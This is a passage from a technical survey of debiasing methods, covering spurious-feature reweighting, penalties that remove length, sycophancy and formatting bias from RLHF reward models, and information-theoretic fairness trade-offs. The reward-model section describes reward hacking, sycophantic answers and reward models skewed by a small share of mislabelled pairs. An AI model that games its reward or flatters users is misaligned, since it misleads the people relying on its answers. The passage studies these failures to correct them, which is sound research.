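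The simple-model penalty gained 28 points on CelebA and 12 on Waterbirds, compared with 14 and 6 for label noise. But it used a larger network and labelled validation data, and it lowered average accuracy on CelebA by 11 points, compared with 1.3 for label noise.

### Reweighting the data instead

More recent work uses a biased model to reweight the training data. Zhao, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, first train a network on part of the data, often half, because they found that smaller samples make spurious features more dominant. They then weight the examples within each class so that the network's features have roughly the same distribution in every class, and train a new classifier on the weighted data. A waterbird on land, for example, gets a high weight because its features resemble those of landbirds.

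This removes the association between the biased features and the outcome, much as rebalancing does with recorded confounders, so the final classifier needs no penalty. The method still assumes that the first network has learned mostly spurious features. If that network has learned valid features, the weights will favour examples in which those features are misleading.

In *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, Zhao and Zhang report that a refined version matches methods that use confounder labels on two-class tasks, and clearly beats them on strongly biased tasks with more classes or several shortcuts. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) collected results for older methods in which labels still helped. CPT, which uses labels, had worst-group accuracies of 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA, compared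 with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT.

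## Reward models for language models

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a reward model learns from these choices to score any answer. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, while a penalty keeps its behavior close to what it was before this training.

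Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the scores r₁ and r₂ of two answers into a probability:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Training adjusts the scores to make the human choices as probable as possible. Here X is the text, Y is the human preference, and C is an attribute, such as an answer's length, that should not affect the score.

A confounder can do more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier. An image classifier that relies on backgrounds has no influence over the photographs it receives, but a chatbot trained with a reward model can write more of whatever the reward model overrates. The chatbot's score then rises without its answers improving, a failure known as reward hacking.

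### Length, agreement and formatting

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, collect evidence that people tend to choose the longer of two answers. In two large datasets, a rule that favours longer answers matches about 57% of human choices. People also favour sycophantic answers, which agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Whether an answer matches the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference.

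Reward models can also learn to prefer certain formatting from a small share of bad labels. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained a reward model on data in which 0.7% of the pairs falsely marked a bold answer as better than the same answer in plain type. Another 1.4% did the same for answers formatted as lists. The model then preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list 92.5% of the time.

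### Comparing rewards across groups

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, penalise differences in the distribution of rewards between values of the confounder. Their objective is

preference loss + β · Σ MMD( P(r|C=m), P(r|C=m′) )

where the sum runs over pairs of confounder values. For length, they sort answers into 10, 20 or 30 bins. MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel measure that did poorly when Müller and Berens compared two sets of features with it. It suits this task better, because the reward is independent of C exactly when its distribution is the same for every value of C.

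The penalty has an unconditional version, which compares all answers, and a conditional version, which compares preferred answers only with each other and rejected answers only with each other. Wang and colleagues' causal argument leads only to the unconditional version. They added the conditional version because, in practice, developers mainly care about the preferred answers.

In Wang and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer with 80% probability and the rejected answer with 20%. They then trained chatbots on the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%. The user's suggested answer in these prompts was always correct, so the experiment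 measures use of a phrase rather than willingness to endorse mistakes. They report no accuracy for this experiment.

They report accuracy for chatbots that classify reviews as positive or negative. In the training data, every positive review was linked to one concept, such as food. Each cell below gives accuracy on reviews that mention a concept, then the size of the bias the concept causes (zero is best), both averaged over three concepts.

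| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1%; 13.9 | 97.7%; 3.8 | 98.6%; 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9%; 18.2 | 88.0%; 11.7 | 57.6%; 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0%; 9.9 | 65.3%; 2.3 | 82.4%; 1.8 |

The conditional penalty left the least bias on all three datasets, probably because it is the stricter requirement here. Each preference pair contains the correct label and the wrong label for the same review, with the correct one preferred. The concept is therefore independent of the preference, and any reward that meets the conditional requirement also meets the unconditional one. On IMDB, the conditional penalty brought accuracy close to chance, and a classifier that guesses has little bias of any kind. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work.

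The unconditional penalty also lowered a score for discrimination by age, race and gender from 0.121 to 0.058, and the conditional penalty lowered it to 0.084. In the length results, which appear only as graphs, chatbots trained with either penalty generally had higher win rates than those trained with a simple length penalty, and stronger penalties made the reward model rank shorter answers higher.

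### An information bound on pairs of answers

Li and colleagues penalise mutual information, which they estimate with CLUB. They subtract the reward model's features for the rejected answer from those for the preferred answer, and use a small classifier to predict from the difference which answer is longer. The same construction works for other attributes. The printed penalty formula has the wrong sign, so minimising it would increase the estimated mutual information, but the text describes the intended direction and the results agree with it.

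The stated aim is for the predicted preference to carry no information about the attribute, without conditioning on the preference label Y. But the method always puts the preferred answer first, so this label is the same for every pair. For length, the penalty is therefore equivalent to I(Z;C|Y) for pairs in random order, where Z is the difference in features and C records which answer is longer. If the penalty reaches zero, the reward model is equally accurate on pairs where people chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one.

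| Attribute | Measure | Ordinary reward model | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Correlation between reward and length | 0.533 | 0.468 |
| Agreement | Accuracy when the rejected answer opens with "Yes, you are right." | 79.7% | 86.2% |
| Bold type | How often the bold version wins | 89.0% | 51.2% |
| Lists | How often the list wins | 92.5% | 52.0% |

The agreement row comes from the most heavily contaminated training data. The improvement for length is modest, and its cause is less clear. Preferred answers in the length training data were shorter on average than rejected ones (623 tokens against 707), so a simple preference for length in the labels does not explain the correlation of 0.533. Li and colleagues attribute it to the ordinary training objective, which they say favors simple patterns. Some of the correlation may also be legitimate, if longer answers in the test set were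 better.

Answer quality also improved. A Llama 3.1 chatbot averaged 62.8% accuracy over nine benchmarks before training with a reward model, 63.3% after training with an ordinary one, and 66.2% after training with a penalised one. In a separate comparison judged by another language model, the chatbot trained with the penalty had a win rate of 54.3% against the original, with answers averaging 679 tokens instead of 754. In the formatting experiment, the reward model's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on one part of a standard benchmark but rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points on the other three.

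Li and colleagues object that Wang and colleagues' MMD penalty may force groups of answers that differ in quality to have similar scores. The objection applies to the unconditional version when better answers are more common at some lengths. The conditional version avoids much of the problem by comparing preferred answers only with other preferred answers.

### A judgement caused by the text

A person reads two answers before choosing one, so the text causes the outcome. As with the helpful reviews, the causal theory usually supports the unconditional requirement here, unless selection links the confounder to the outcome. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, add that users' traits can be confounders. For example, someone who likes detail might both write prompts that call for long answers and prefer long answers.

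Suppose the better of two answers is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. People choose the better answer 90% of the time when it is longer and 70% of the time when it is shorter. A reward model that judged quality perfectly and ignored length would agree with 87.5% of their choices of a shorter answer, but only 75% of their choices of a longer one. The unconditional penalty on this model is zero because quality and length are independent. The conditional penalty is positive, and the model could lower it by giving longer answers extra reward, which is the bias the penalty was meant to remove. The distortion is small in this example, with conditional mutual information of 0.018 bits, compared with 0.971 bits for a model that follows length alone.

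In their sycophancy experiments, Wang and colleagues inserted a flattering phrase according to which answer was already preferred. The outcome therefore influenced the confounder, which then changed the text, as in an anti-causal problem. With real preferences, people see the flattery before they choose, so the conditional penalty's success in these experiments fits the theory but is weak evidence that it would work on real preferences.

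### When length is part of quality

A complete explanation often needs more words than an incomplete one, so a reward model that rewards completeness will give longer answers higher scores on average. Both penalties discourage this whether the extra words are useful detail or padding, because they use only the statistical association between reward and length.

Counterfactual invariance could in principle distinguish a reward for length from a reward for content that takes more words, since padding an answer should not raise its reward. Wang and colleagues start from this requirement but note that it is very hard to write a version of a 100-word answer that differs only in being 50 words long. They therefore enforce independence between reward and length, which they describe as only a necessary condition that may guide the model towards invariance. Independence isn't even necessary if the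 content determines the length, because a reward based only on completeness would be unaffected by padding and still be associated with length.

The loss of useful information also appears in experiments. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which two methods of removing length from rewards lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. Li and colleagues found that raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on the hard part of a benchmark from 47.9% to 64.4%, but reduced it on the easy part, where simple cues often suffice, from 88.9% to 74.9%. On another benchmark, accuracy fell significantly at the higher weight, which they call an over-correction. They use a weight of 1 in their main experiments.

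Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to create pairs of answers instead of requiring independence. Some pairs differ in a specific aspect of quality, such as factual accuracy. Others differ mainly in irrelevant ways, and they label these as ties. These examples could teach a reward model to ignore padding while still valuing detail, if the language model can change one without changing the other.

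### Newer methods and shifting biases

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not need a recorded confounder. The method splits the features into two parts, computes the reward from the first part only, and limits how much information that part carries. An adversary discourages the encoder from storing information about preferences in the second part. When a sycophantic phrase opened 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training, the method's accuracy on dialogue was 70.6%, 1.7 points lower than with clean training data. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell 11.4 points, to 59.2%.

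The objective does not fully explain this success. If length or flattery predicts preferences, both the preference loss and the adversary push it into the part of the representation that determines the reward. Only the limit on information counteracts this, and that limit also applies to genuine signs of quality. Yang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models scored shorter answers higher on mathematics problems, so a fixed penalty on length would make the bias worse there.

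*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) conditions on whether an answer is correct instead of whether people prefer it. It estimates how the reward varies with length among correct answers and among incorrect ones, then subtracts this trend while keeping the gap between the two groups. Training made the chatbot's answers 35.2% shorter without the correction and 33.6% longer with the full correction, so removing the trend from the reward did not keep length stable.

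Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot with a simple length penalty, which cut its average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. Its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Cautious answers need extra words to express doubt, so a length penalty may favour confident ones. This penalty acted directly on length, so the experiment does not show that a conditional penalty would have the same effect. Li and colleagues' results show a milder conflict between corrections. Penalising agreement alone raised accuracy on the test with misleading agreement from 82.6% to 88.6%, but adding a length penalty reduced it to 84.4%.

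Some tests can miss such failures. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a method that reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, which compete during training, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward model can succeed with one chatbot and fail with another because each produces different answers during training.

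They recommend training at least two different starting models with the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the chatbots' answers as well as their correctness. Li and colleagues measured accuracy, win rates and length after training, but not confidence or sycophancy.

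## What invariance costs in predictive power

Many of the penalties described so far reduced accuracy on data that resembled the training set. Better estimates or more stable training could recover some of that loss, but some of it follows from the data themselves, and no training method can avoid it. Xu analyses this unavoidable part for separation, using two quantities:

u = I(Ŷ;Y)

v = I(Ŷ;C|Y)

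The utility, u, is the information the prediction carries about the outcome. The violation, v, is the CMI between the prediction and the confounder given the outcome, which is zero exactly when separation holds. The prediction can be a yes-or-no answer or a probability. The predictor can take both X and C as inputs, for example when a census record includes a gender column.

### The information budget

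The chain rule links the two quantities:

u + v = I(Ŷ;(Y,C))

The information the prediction contains about the outcome and the confounder together is therefore the sum of utility and violation. Xu calls this sum a budget because the inputs limit it. Utility u is at most I((X,C);Y), and violation v is at most H(C|Y) if C is discrete. The identity alone does not force a trade-off, because a predictor need not use the whole budget, so utility can rise while violation stays at zero or rises too.

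Suppose the outcome is a fair coin flip. An object's shape agrees with the outcome 75% of the time and C agrees with it 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the two cues agree, a predictor that uses both gives a probability of 96% to the outcome they indicate. When they conflict, it gives 75% to the outcome that C indicates. The table also includes a predictor that answers "yes" or "no" when the cues agree and "unsure" when they conflict. Its accuracy is calculated by treating each "unsure" as a random guess.

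| Predictor | u (bits) | v (bits) | Accuracy, C agrees 90% | Accuracy, C agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 0.189 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Both cues, three answers | 0.544 | 0.226 | 82.5% | 42.5% |
| Both cues, exact probabilities | 0.601 | 0.469 | 90% | 10% |

Relying on shape alone lowers accuracy by 15 points on data like the training set, but raises it by 65 points if C's agreement falls to 10%. Because u and v describe only the training distribution, they reflect the loss but not the gain. Recalculating u after the shift would not reveal the failure either. It would still be 0.601 bits for the predictor with exact probabilities, because a cue that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time to a user who knows to reverse it, which the trained predictor does not do.

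### The shape of the frontier

The frontier is the highest utility available at each level of violation. Xu proves that it is concave if predictors can randomise. Randomising between two predictors means flipping a biased coin for each case, using the predictor it selects, and revealing the coin's result along with the prediction. Both u and v are then weighted averages of the two predictors' values. Mixtures of two deterministic predictors can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, any point on the frontier. Because the frontier is concave, each further reduction in violation of the same size lowers utility by at least as much as the one before.

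In the example, an equal mixture of shape alone and exact probabilities has u = 0.395 and v = 0.235. The predictor with three answers has higher u and lower v. Among predictors that use only these two cues, the frontier consists of two straight lines, from shape alone to three answers and from there to exact probabilities. Moving from exact probabilities to three answers removes just over half of the violation and lowers utility by 0.057 bits. Removing the rest lowers utility by another 0.356 bits. Much of the danger remains after the first step, since the predictor with three answers is only 42.5% accurate after the shift.

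To estimate how much utility is lost by enforcing separation, Xu suggests training one network with C as an input and one without it, then drawing a straight line between their values of u and v. In the example, this line has a slope of 0.88 bits of utility per bit of violation, but the frontier's true slope near v = 0 is 1.58. The line underestimates the slope there because the frontier is concave. Real networks may also lie below the frontier, which adds another error.

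How steep the curve looks also depends on how violation is measured. Suppose a classifier gives only yes-or-no answers and follows the shape, except that it follows C in a random 10% of the cases where the two conflict. Its detection rates at the two values of C then differ by 10 percentage points, its accuracy is 76.5%, and v is 0.0034 bits. If it follows C in 20% of these cases, the gap is 20 points, accuracy is 78%, and v is 0.0133 bits. Both steps add 1.5 points of accuracy, but the second adds about three times as much to v, because v grows with the square of the gap when the gap is small. A curve that is straight when plotted against differences in error rates can therefore be very steep near v = 0 when plotted against CMI.

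*Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds* (2024) puts an upper bound directly on the accuracy of any yes-or-no classifier whose error rates violate equalized odds by no more than a chosen limit. In the shape example, the best possible accuracy is 75% when no difference in error rates is allowed, and it rises by 1.5 points for every 10 points of difference allowed.

### When a trade-off is unavoidable

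Xu's trade-off theorem assumes that the input X is independent of the confounder C given the outcome Y, and that every combination of C and Y is possible (the overlap condition). Under these assumptions, the highest utility a prediction can achieve while satisfying separation (v = 0) is the highest utility available from X alone.

When X is independent of C given Y, a predictor f(X,C) that satisfies separation can be replaced by f(X,c₀), with c₀ a fixed value of C, without changing its utility. The two predictors agree on cases with outcome y and C = c₀. By separation, f(X,C) has the same distribution in this group as among all cases with outcome y. The same is true of f(X,c₀), because X is independent of C given Y. The two predictors therefore have the same distribution for each outcome, and so the same utility, although f(X,c₀) uses only X.

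Overlap ensures that some cases with each outcome have C = c₀. Without it, the theorem can fail. If C always equals Y, a predictor that copies C has v = 0 and the maximum utility, even if X is useless.

The assumption about X is more restrictive. It holds for the shape feature, but not for a brain scan that shows the patient's age. In the HIV study, the network's predictions violated separation even though it did not receive age as a separate input. Xu acknowledges that the assumption may not hold for raw data, and points to methods that transform the input to satisfy the assumption.

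Even under both assumptions, separation does not reduce predictive power when X determines the outcome, because X is then enough to predict it perfectly without C. The loss comes from outcomes that X only partly determines, where C could supply some of the missing information.

On the Adult census data, a network without gender as an input had a violation near zero, while one with gender had higher utility but a positive violation. Xu presents this as an illustration of the theorem and as evidence for its assumption about X. The evidence is weak, because a network's predictions can be almost independent of gender given income even if other columns, such as occupation, reveal gender.

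### What a small violation still permits

Under Xu's limit from the first section, any bounded test can detect an average covariance of at most √(2v) within outcomes. The proof first bounds the covariance within each outcome by twice the total variation distance between the joint distribution of Ŷ and C and the product of their separate distributions. Pinsker's inequality then bounds this distance using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and averaging over outcomes gives the result. The limit holds for every such test, including those nobody had thought of when the model was trained.

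The restriction to bounded functions matters for small groups. Xu shows that no similar limit holds for correlation, which divides the covariance by the standard deviations. If one person in a thousand has a trait and the prediction flags exactly those people, the correlation is 1, but the mutual information is only 0.0079 nats. The average violation can therefore be low even when the prediction completely exposes a rare group.

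### Counting instead of training a critic

When outcome and confounder take only a few values, Xu estimates v from sample frequencies, an approach called plug-in estimation. For each batch, the method groups cases by outcome and confounder, averages the predicted probabilities in each group, and compares these averages with the average for everyone with the same outcome:

v̂ = Σ_y p̂(y) Σ_c p̂(c|y) · D( p̂(ŷ|y,c) ‖ p̂(ŷ|y) )

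The hats mark frequencies and averages within the batch. Suppose half the people in a batch have a disease, and half of those are women. Among people with the disease, the classifier gives men an average probability of 0.8 and women 0.6. Among healthy people, it gives men and women the same average. The two divergences from the average of 0.7 for everyone with the disease are 0.0257 and 0.0226 nats. Their mean is 0.0242, and since only half the batch has the disease, the estimate is 0.0121 nats.

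Averaging makes the estimate differentiable but discards information. Suppose a classifier gives every man with the disease a probability of 0.5, and gives half the women with the disease 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The averages match, so patients with the disease add nothing to the penalty. With a threshold of 0.7, however, the classifier would detect half of these women and none of the men. The estimate measures the violation for an answer drawn at random according to the predicted probability, not for the probability itself or for a thresholded decision.

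For ordinary counts of definite answers, Xu gives the average error of the estimate from n cases as approximately

K_Y (K_Ŷ − 1)(K_C − 1) / 2n nats

where each K is the number of values that variable can take. The error is positive, so the estimate tends to be too high, whereas the lower bounds used in adversarial training tend to be too low. With 256 cases and three binary variables, the formula gives about 0.004 nats.

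With 20 outcomes, 20 possible predictions and 9 groups, the formula gives about 5.9 nats at the same batch size, which is impossible because neither the CMI nor its estimate from counts can exceed ln 9, or 2.2 nats. The formula holds only when n is large enough to fill every combination of prediction, outcome and group. Here, 256 cases are spread across 180 combinations of outcome and group, each with 20 possible predictions. Averaged probabilities vary less than counts of definite answers, so the error of Xu's training penalty may be much smaller, but the formula can't be used to estimate it.

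If groups are so sparse that each combination of outcome and group contains one person, the group averages are individual predictions, and the penalty pulls together the predictions of all people with the same outcome. It then penalizes useful differences between them as well as differences due to the confounder. The loose upper bound from a noisy encoder has a similar effect.

In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) use a similar penalty based on counts. They prefer it to adversarial and variational estimators because it takes less computation and avoids the underestimation and instability that lower bounds can cause. They warn that batches must contain representative samples of every group. On the Adult data, with eight groups defined by sex, race and relationship status, the penalty worked less well when applied only to people with high incomes, who make up about a quarter of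 the data. They attribute this to unreliable estimates for small groups, particularly non-white people.

Invariance violations may also be low on the training data but higher on new data. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) bounds this gap for demographic parity and equalized odds, and its experiments support its theoretical conclusion that group imbalance affects the gap.

### Bank customers, census records and faces

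Xu compared the counting penalty with several alternatives, using the same small network for all the neural methods. The Bank dataset records whether 45,211 customers opened a term deposit, with marital status as the confounder. In Adult, the outcome is income and the confounder is gender. In CelebA, the network uses features precomputed by a fixed image network to predict whether a person is smiling, and gender is again the confounder.

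The adversary in this comparison predicts the confounder C from hidden features without receiving the outcome Y. FR-Train's adversary receives both the prediction and the outcome. InfoFair uses a contrastive estimate within each outcome. Fair Dummy trains a network to distinguish real confounder values from values drawn at random given the outcome.

For each method, the table gives the best AUC among settings with an error-rate gap of at most 0.01, and among those with a gap of at most 0.02. The gap is the average of the differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates, with labels drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. A dash means no setting met the limit.

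| Method | Bank | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting penalty | 0.880; 0.914 | 0.793; 0.794 | 0.894; 0.909 |
| Adversary | 0.518; 0.901 | 0.599; 0.599 | –; – |
| FR-Train | 0.507; 0.909 | 0.511; 0.511 | –; – |
| InfoFair | –; 0.844 | –; – | 0.500; 0.500 |
| Fair Dummy | 0.623; 0.908 | 0.736; 0.754 | –; – |

The counting penalty did best throughout the table. On Bank, its lead over the nearest rival was 0.257 at the strict limit of 0.01 but only 0.005 at the looser limit of 0.02. Tightening the limit reduced the counting penalty's AUC by 0.034 on Bank but by less than 0.001 on Adult. Xu's plots of u against v show the same contrast, with a sharp bend near v = 0 on Bank and a gentle slope on Adult. Both plots use the same units, so the bend on Bank cannot be due to the units alone.

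The Adult results also show that the penalty was not always necessary. An unpenalised network that did not receive gender had a gap of 0.012 and an AUC of 0.793, practically the same as the penalised network's at the looser limit.

The methods rank differently on accuracy. On Bank at the strict limit, the adversary's best accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 83.0% for the counting penalty. But none of the adversary's qualifying settings had an AUC above 0.518, so it ranked customers barely better than chance. It probably made nearly the same prediction for everyone, which can give high accuracy when most customers have the same outcome.

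On CelebA, the counting penalty's result at the strict limit has a similar weakness. The AUC was 0.894, but answers sampled from the predicted probabilities were right only 54.5% of the time. The network must have ranked faces well while keeping most of its probabilities near 50%. A network could satisfy Vasudeva and colleagues' penalty on similarity to a simple model in the same way.

Xu also evaluated thresholded decisions, and there the advantage largely disappeared. On CelebA with a gap of at most 0.05, the counting penalty was 83.5% accurate, compared with 84.0% for FairDRO, which gives more weight to groups with high losses, and 84.3% for a method that explicitly limits error rates. With a gap of at most 0.02, the only qualifying setting of the counting penalty had an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. The network that met this limit with random answers must therefore have had a wider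 gap once a threshold was applied. Xu emphasises the opposite problem, that thresholding can hide a dependence on gender that remains in the probabilities. Both problems are reasons to test predictions in the form that people will use.

The hardest task was to predict a person's occupation, out of 20, from 2,576 census records covering nine racial groups. Among settings with a CMI of at most 0.005 nats, the accuracy of random answers was 8.7% with the counting penalty, 8.7% with FR-Train, 8.2% with InfoFair and 5.5% with the adversary, compared with 5% for uniform guessing. FR-Train was again competitive with 575,989 records, so an adversary that receives the outcome can work well when data are plentiful.

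Xu found similar curves on the small dataset for batches of 512 to 4,096 records and concluded that the estimate was stable. But with five-fold cross-validation, each training set has only about 2,060 records, so the two largest batch sizes are practically the same. Dividing the loss and the penalty by the sizes of their gradients made a bigger difference than changing the batch size. Without this step, the networks learned much less about occupation.

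### The higher price of unconditional invariance

Requiring features to be independent of C altogether can be expensive even when the input determines the outcome. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculate the exact cost for a binary outcome and confounder that are both functions of the input:

maximum of I(Z;Y) when I(Z;C) = 0 is H(Y) − Δ·H(C)

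Here Δ is the difference between the outcome rates at the two values of C. If Y and C are fair coins that agree 90% of the time, Δ is 0.8, so an invariant representation can carry at most 0.2 bits about Y. One such representation reveals Y whenever the coins disagree and in an equal number of cases where they agree, and reveals nothing in the remaining 80%. A classifier using it is right 60% of the time. Separation, by contrast, allows a perfect predictor from the same input.

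The drop in predictive power also depends on how evenly the population divides into groups, because H(C) is largest when the groups are equal in size. If one group is very small, a representation can become invariant by discarding information mainly about that group, which barely changes the average loss.

In the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. Zhao, Dan and colleagues calculate that an invariant representation can carry at most 0.628 bits about income, about 0.18 bits less than the full information. The features of an ordinary network carried 0.216 bits about income and 0.092 about gender, and adversarial training reduced these to 0.202 and 0.068. Zhao's team concludes that all the representations it tested are suboptimal. That conclusion relies on the assumption that census records determine income. If they don't, part of the shortfall comes from the data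 and no representation could remove it.

For continuous variables, the team measures how much of the variance in Y and in C the features can explain. If Y and C have a correlation of ρ, features that explain none of the variance in C can explain at most 1 − ρ² of the variance in Y. This limit is exact when the underlying features are normally distributed. With ρ = 0.8, the limit is 36%. It rises to 46% if the features may explain 1% of the variance in C, and to 68% if they may explain 10%. Here too, near-perfect invariance therefore sacrifices much less predictive power than perfect invariance.

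The unconditional requirement lowered accuracy in a comparison by Monnier and colleagues on Adult, with 20 groups defined by sex and race. Their penalty reduced the mutual information between prediction and group from 0.0283 to 0.0045, but accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.8%. A rival method that compares smoothed prediction distributions reached 0.0054 with 60.2% accuracy. Predicting a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate with no dependence on group, so the rival method was less accurate than this constant prediction, and their penalty was only about four points more accurate.

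Replacing mutual information with another measure changes how strictly a penalty controls differences between groups. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, penalise a kernel estimate of the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence between groups' predictions. On five datasets, they report better parity and more equal detection rates, with competitive accuracy. They also prove that for normal distributions this divergence is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and call it tighter for that reason. But this doesn't make it a stronger guarantee, because two groups can have a small Cauchy-Schwarz divergence and a much larger Kullback-Leibler divergence.

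In *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025) look for the most informative representation that satisfies I(Z;C|Y) = 0, carries a limited amount of information about the input, and is only weakly associated with C overall. When that association is very weak, they can approximate mutual information by squared distances and solve some cases with a formula. They assume, as Xu's theorem does, that X and C are independent given Y. Since their encoder receives only X, every representation it could compute already satisfies I(Z;C|Y) = 0, so any loss of utility must come from the other two constraints.
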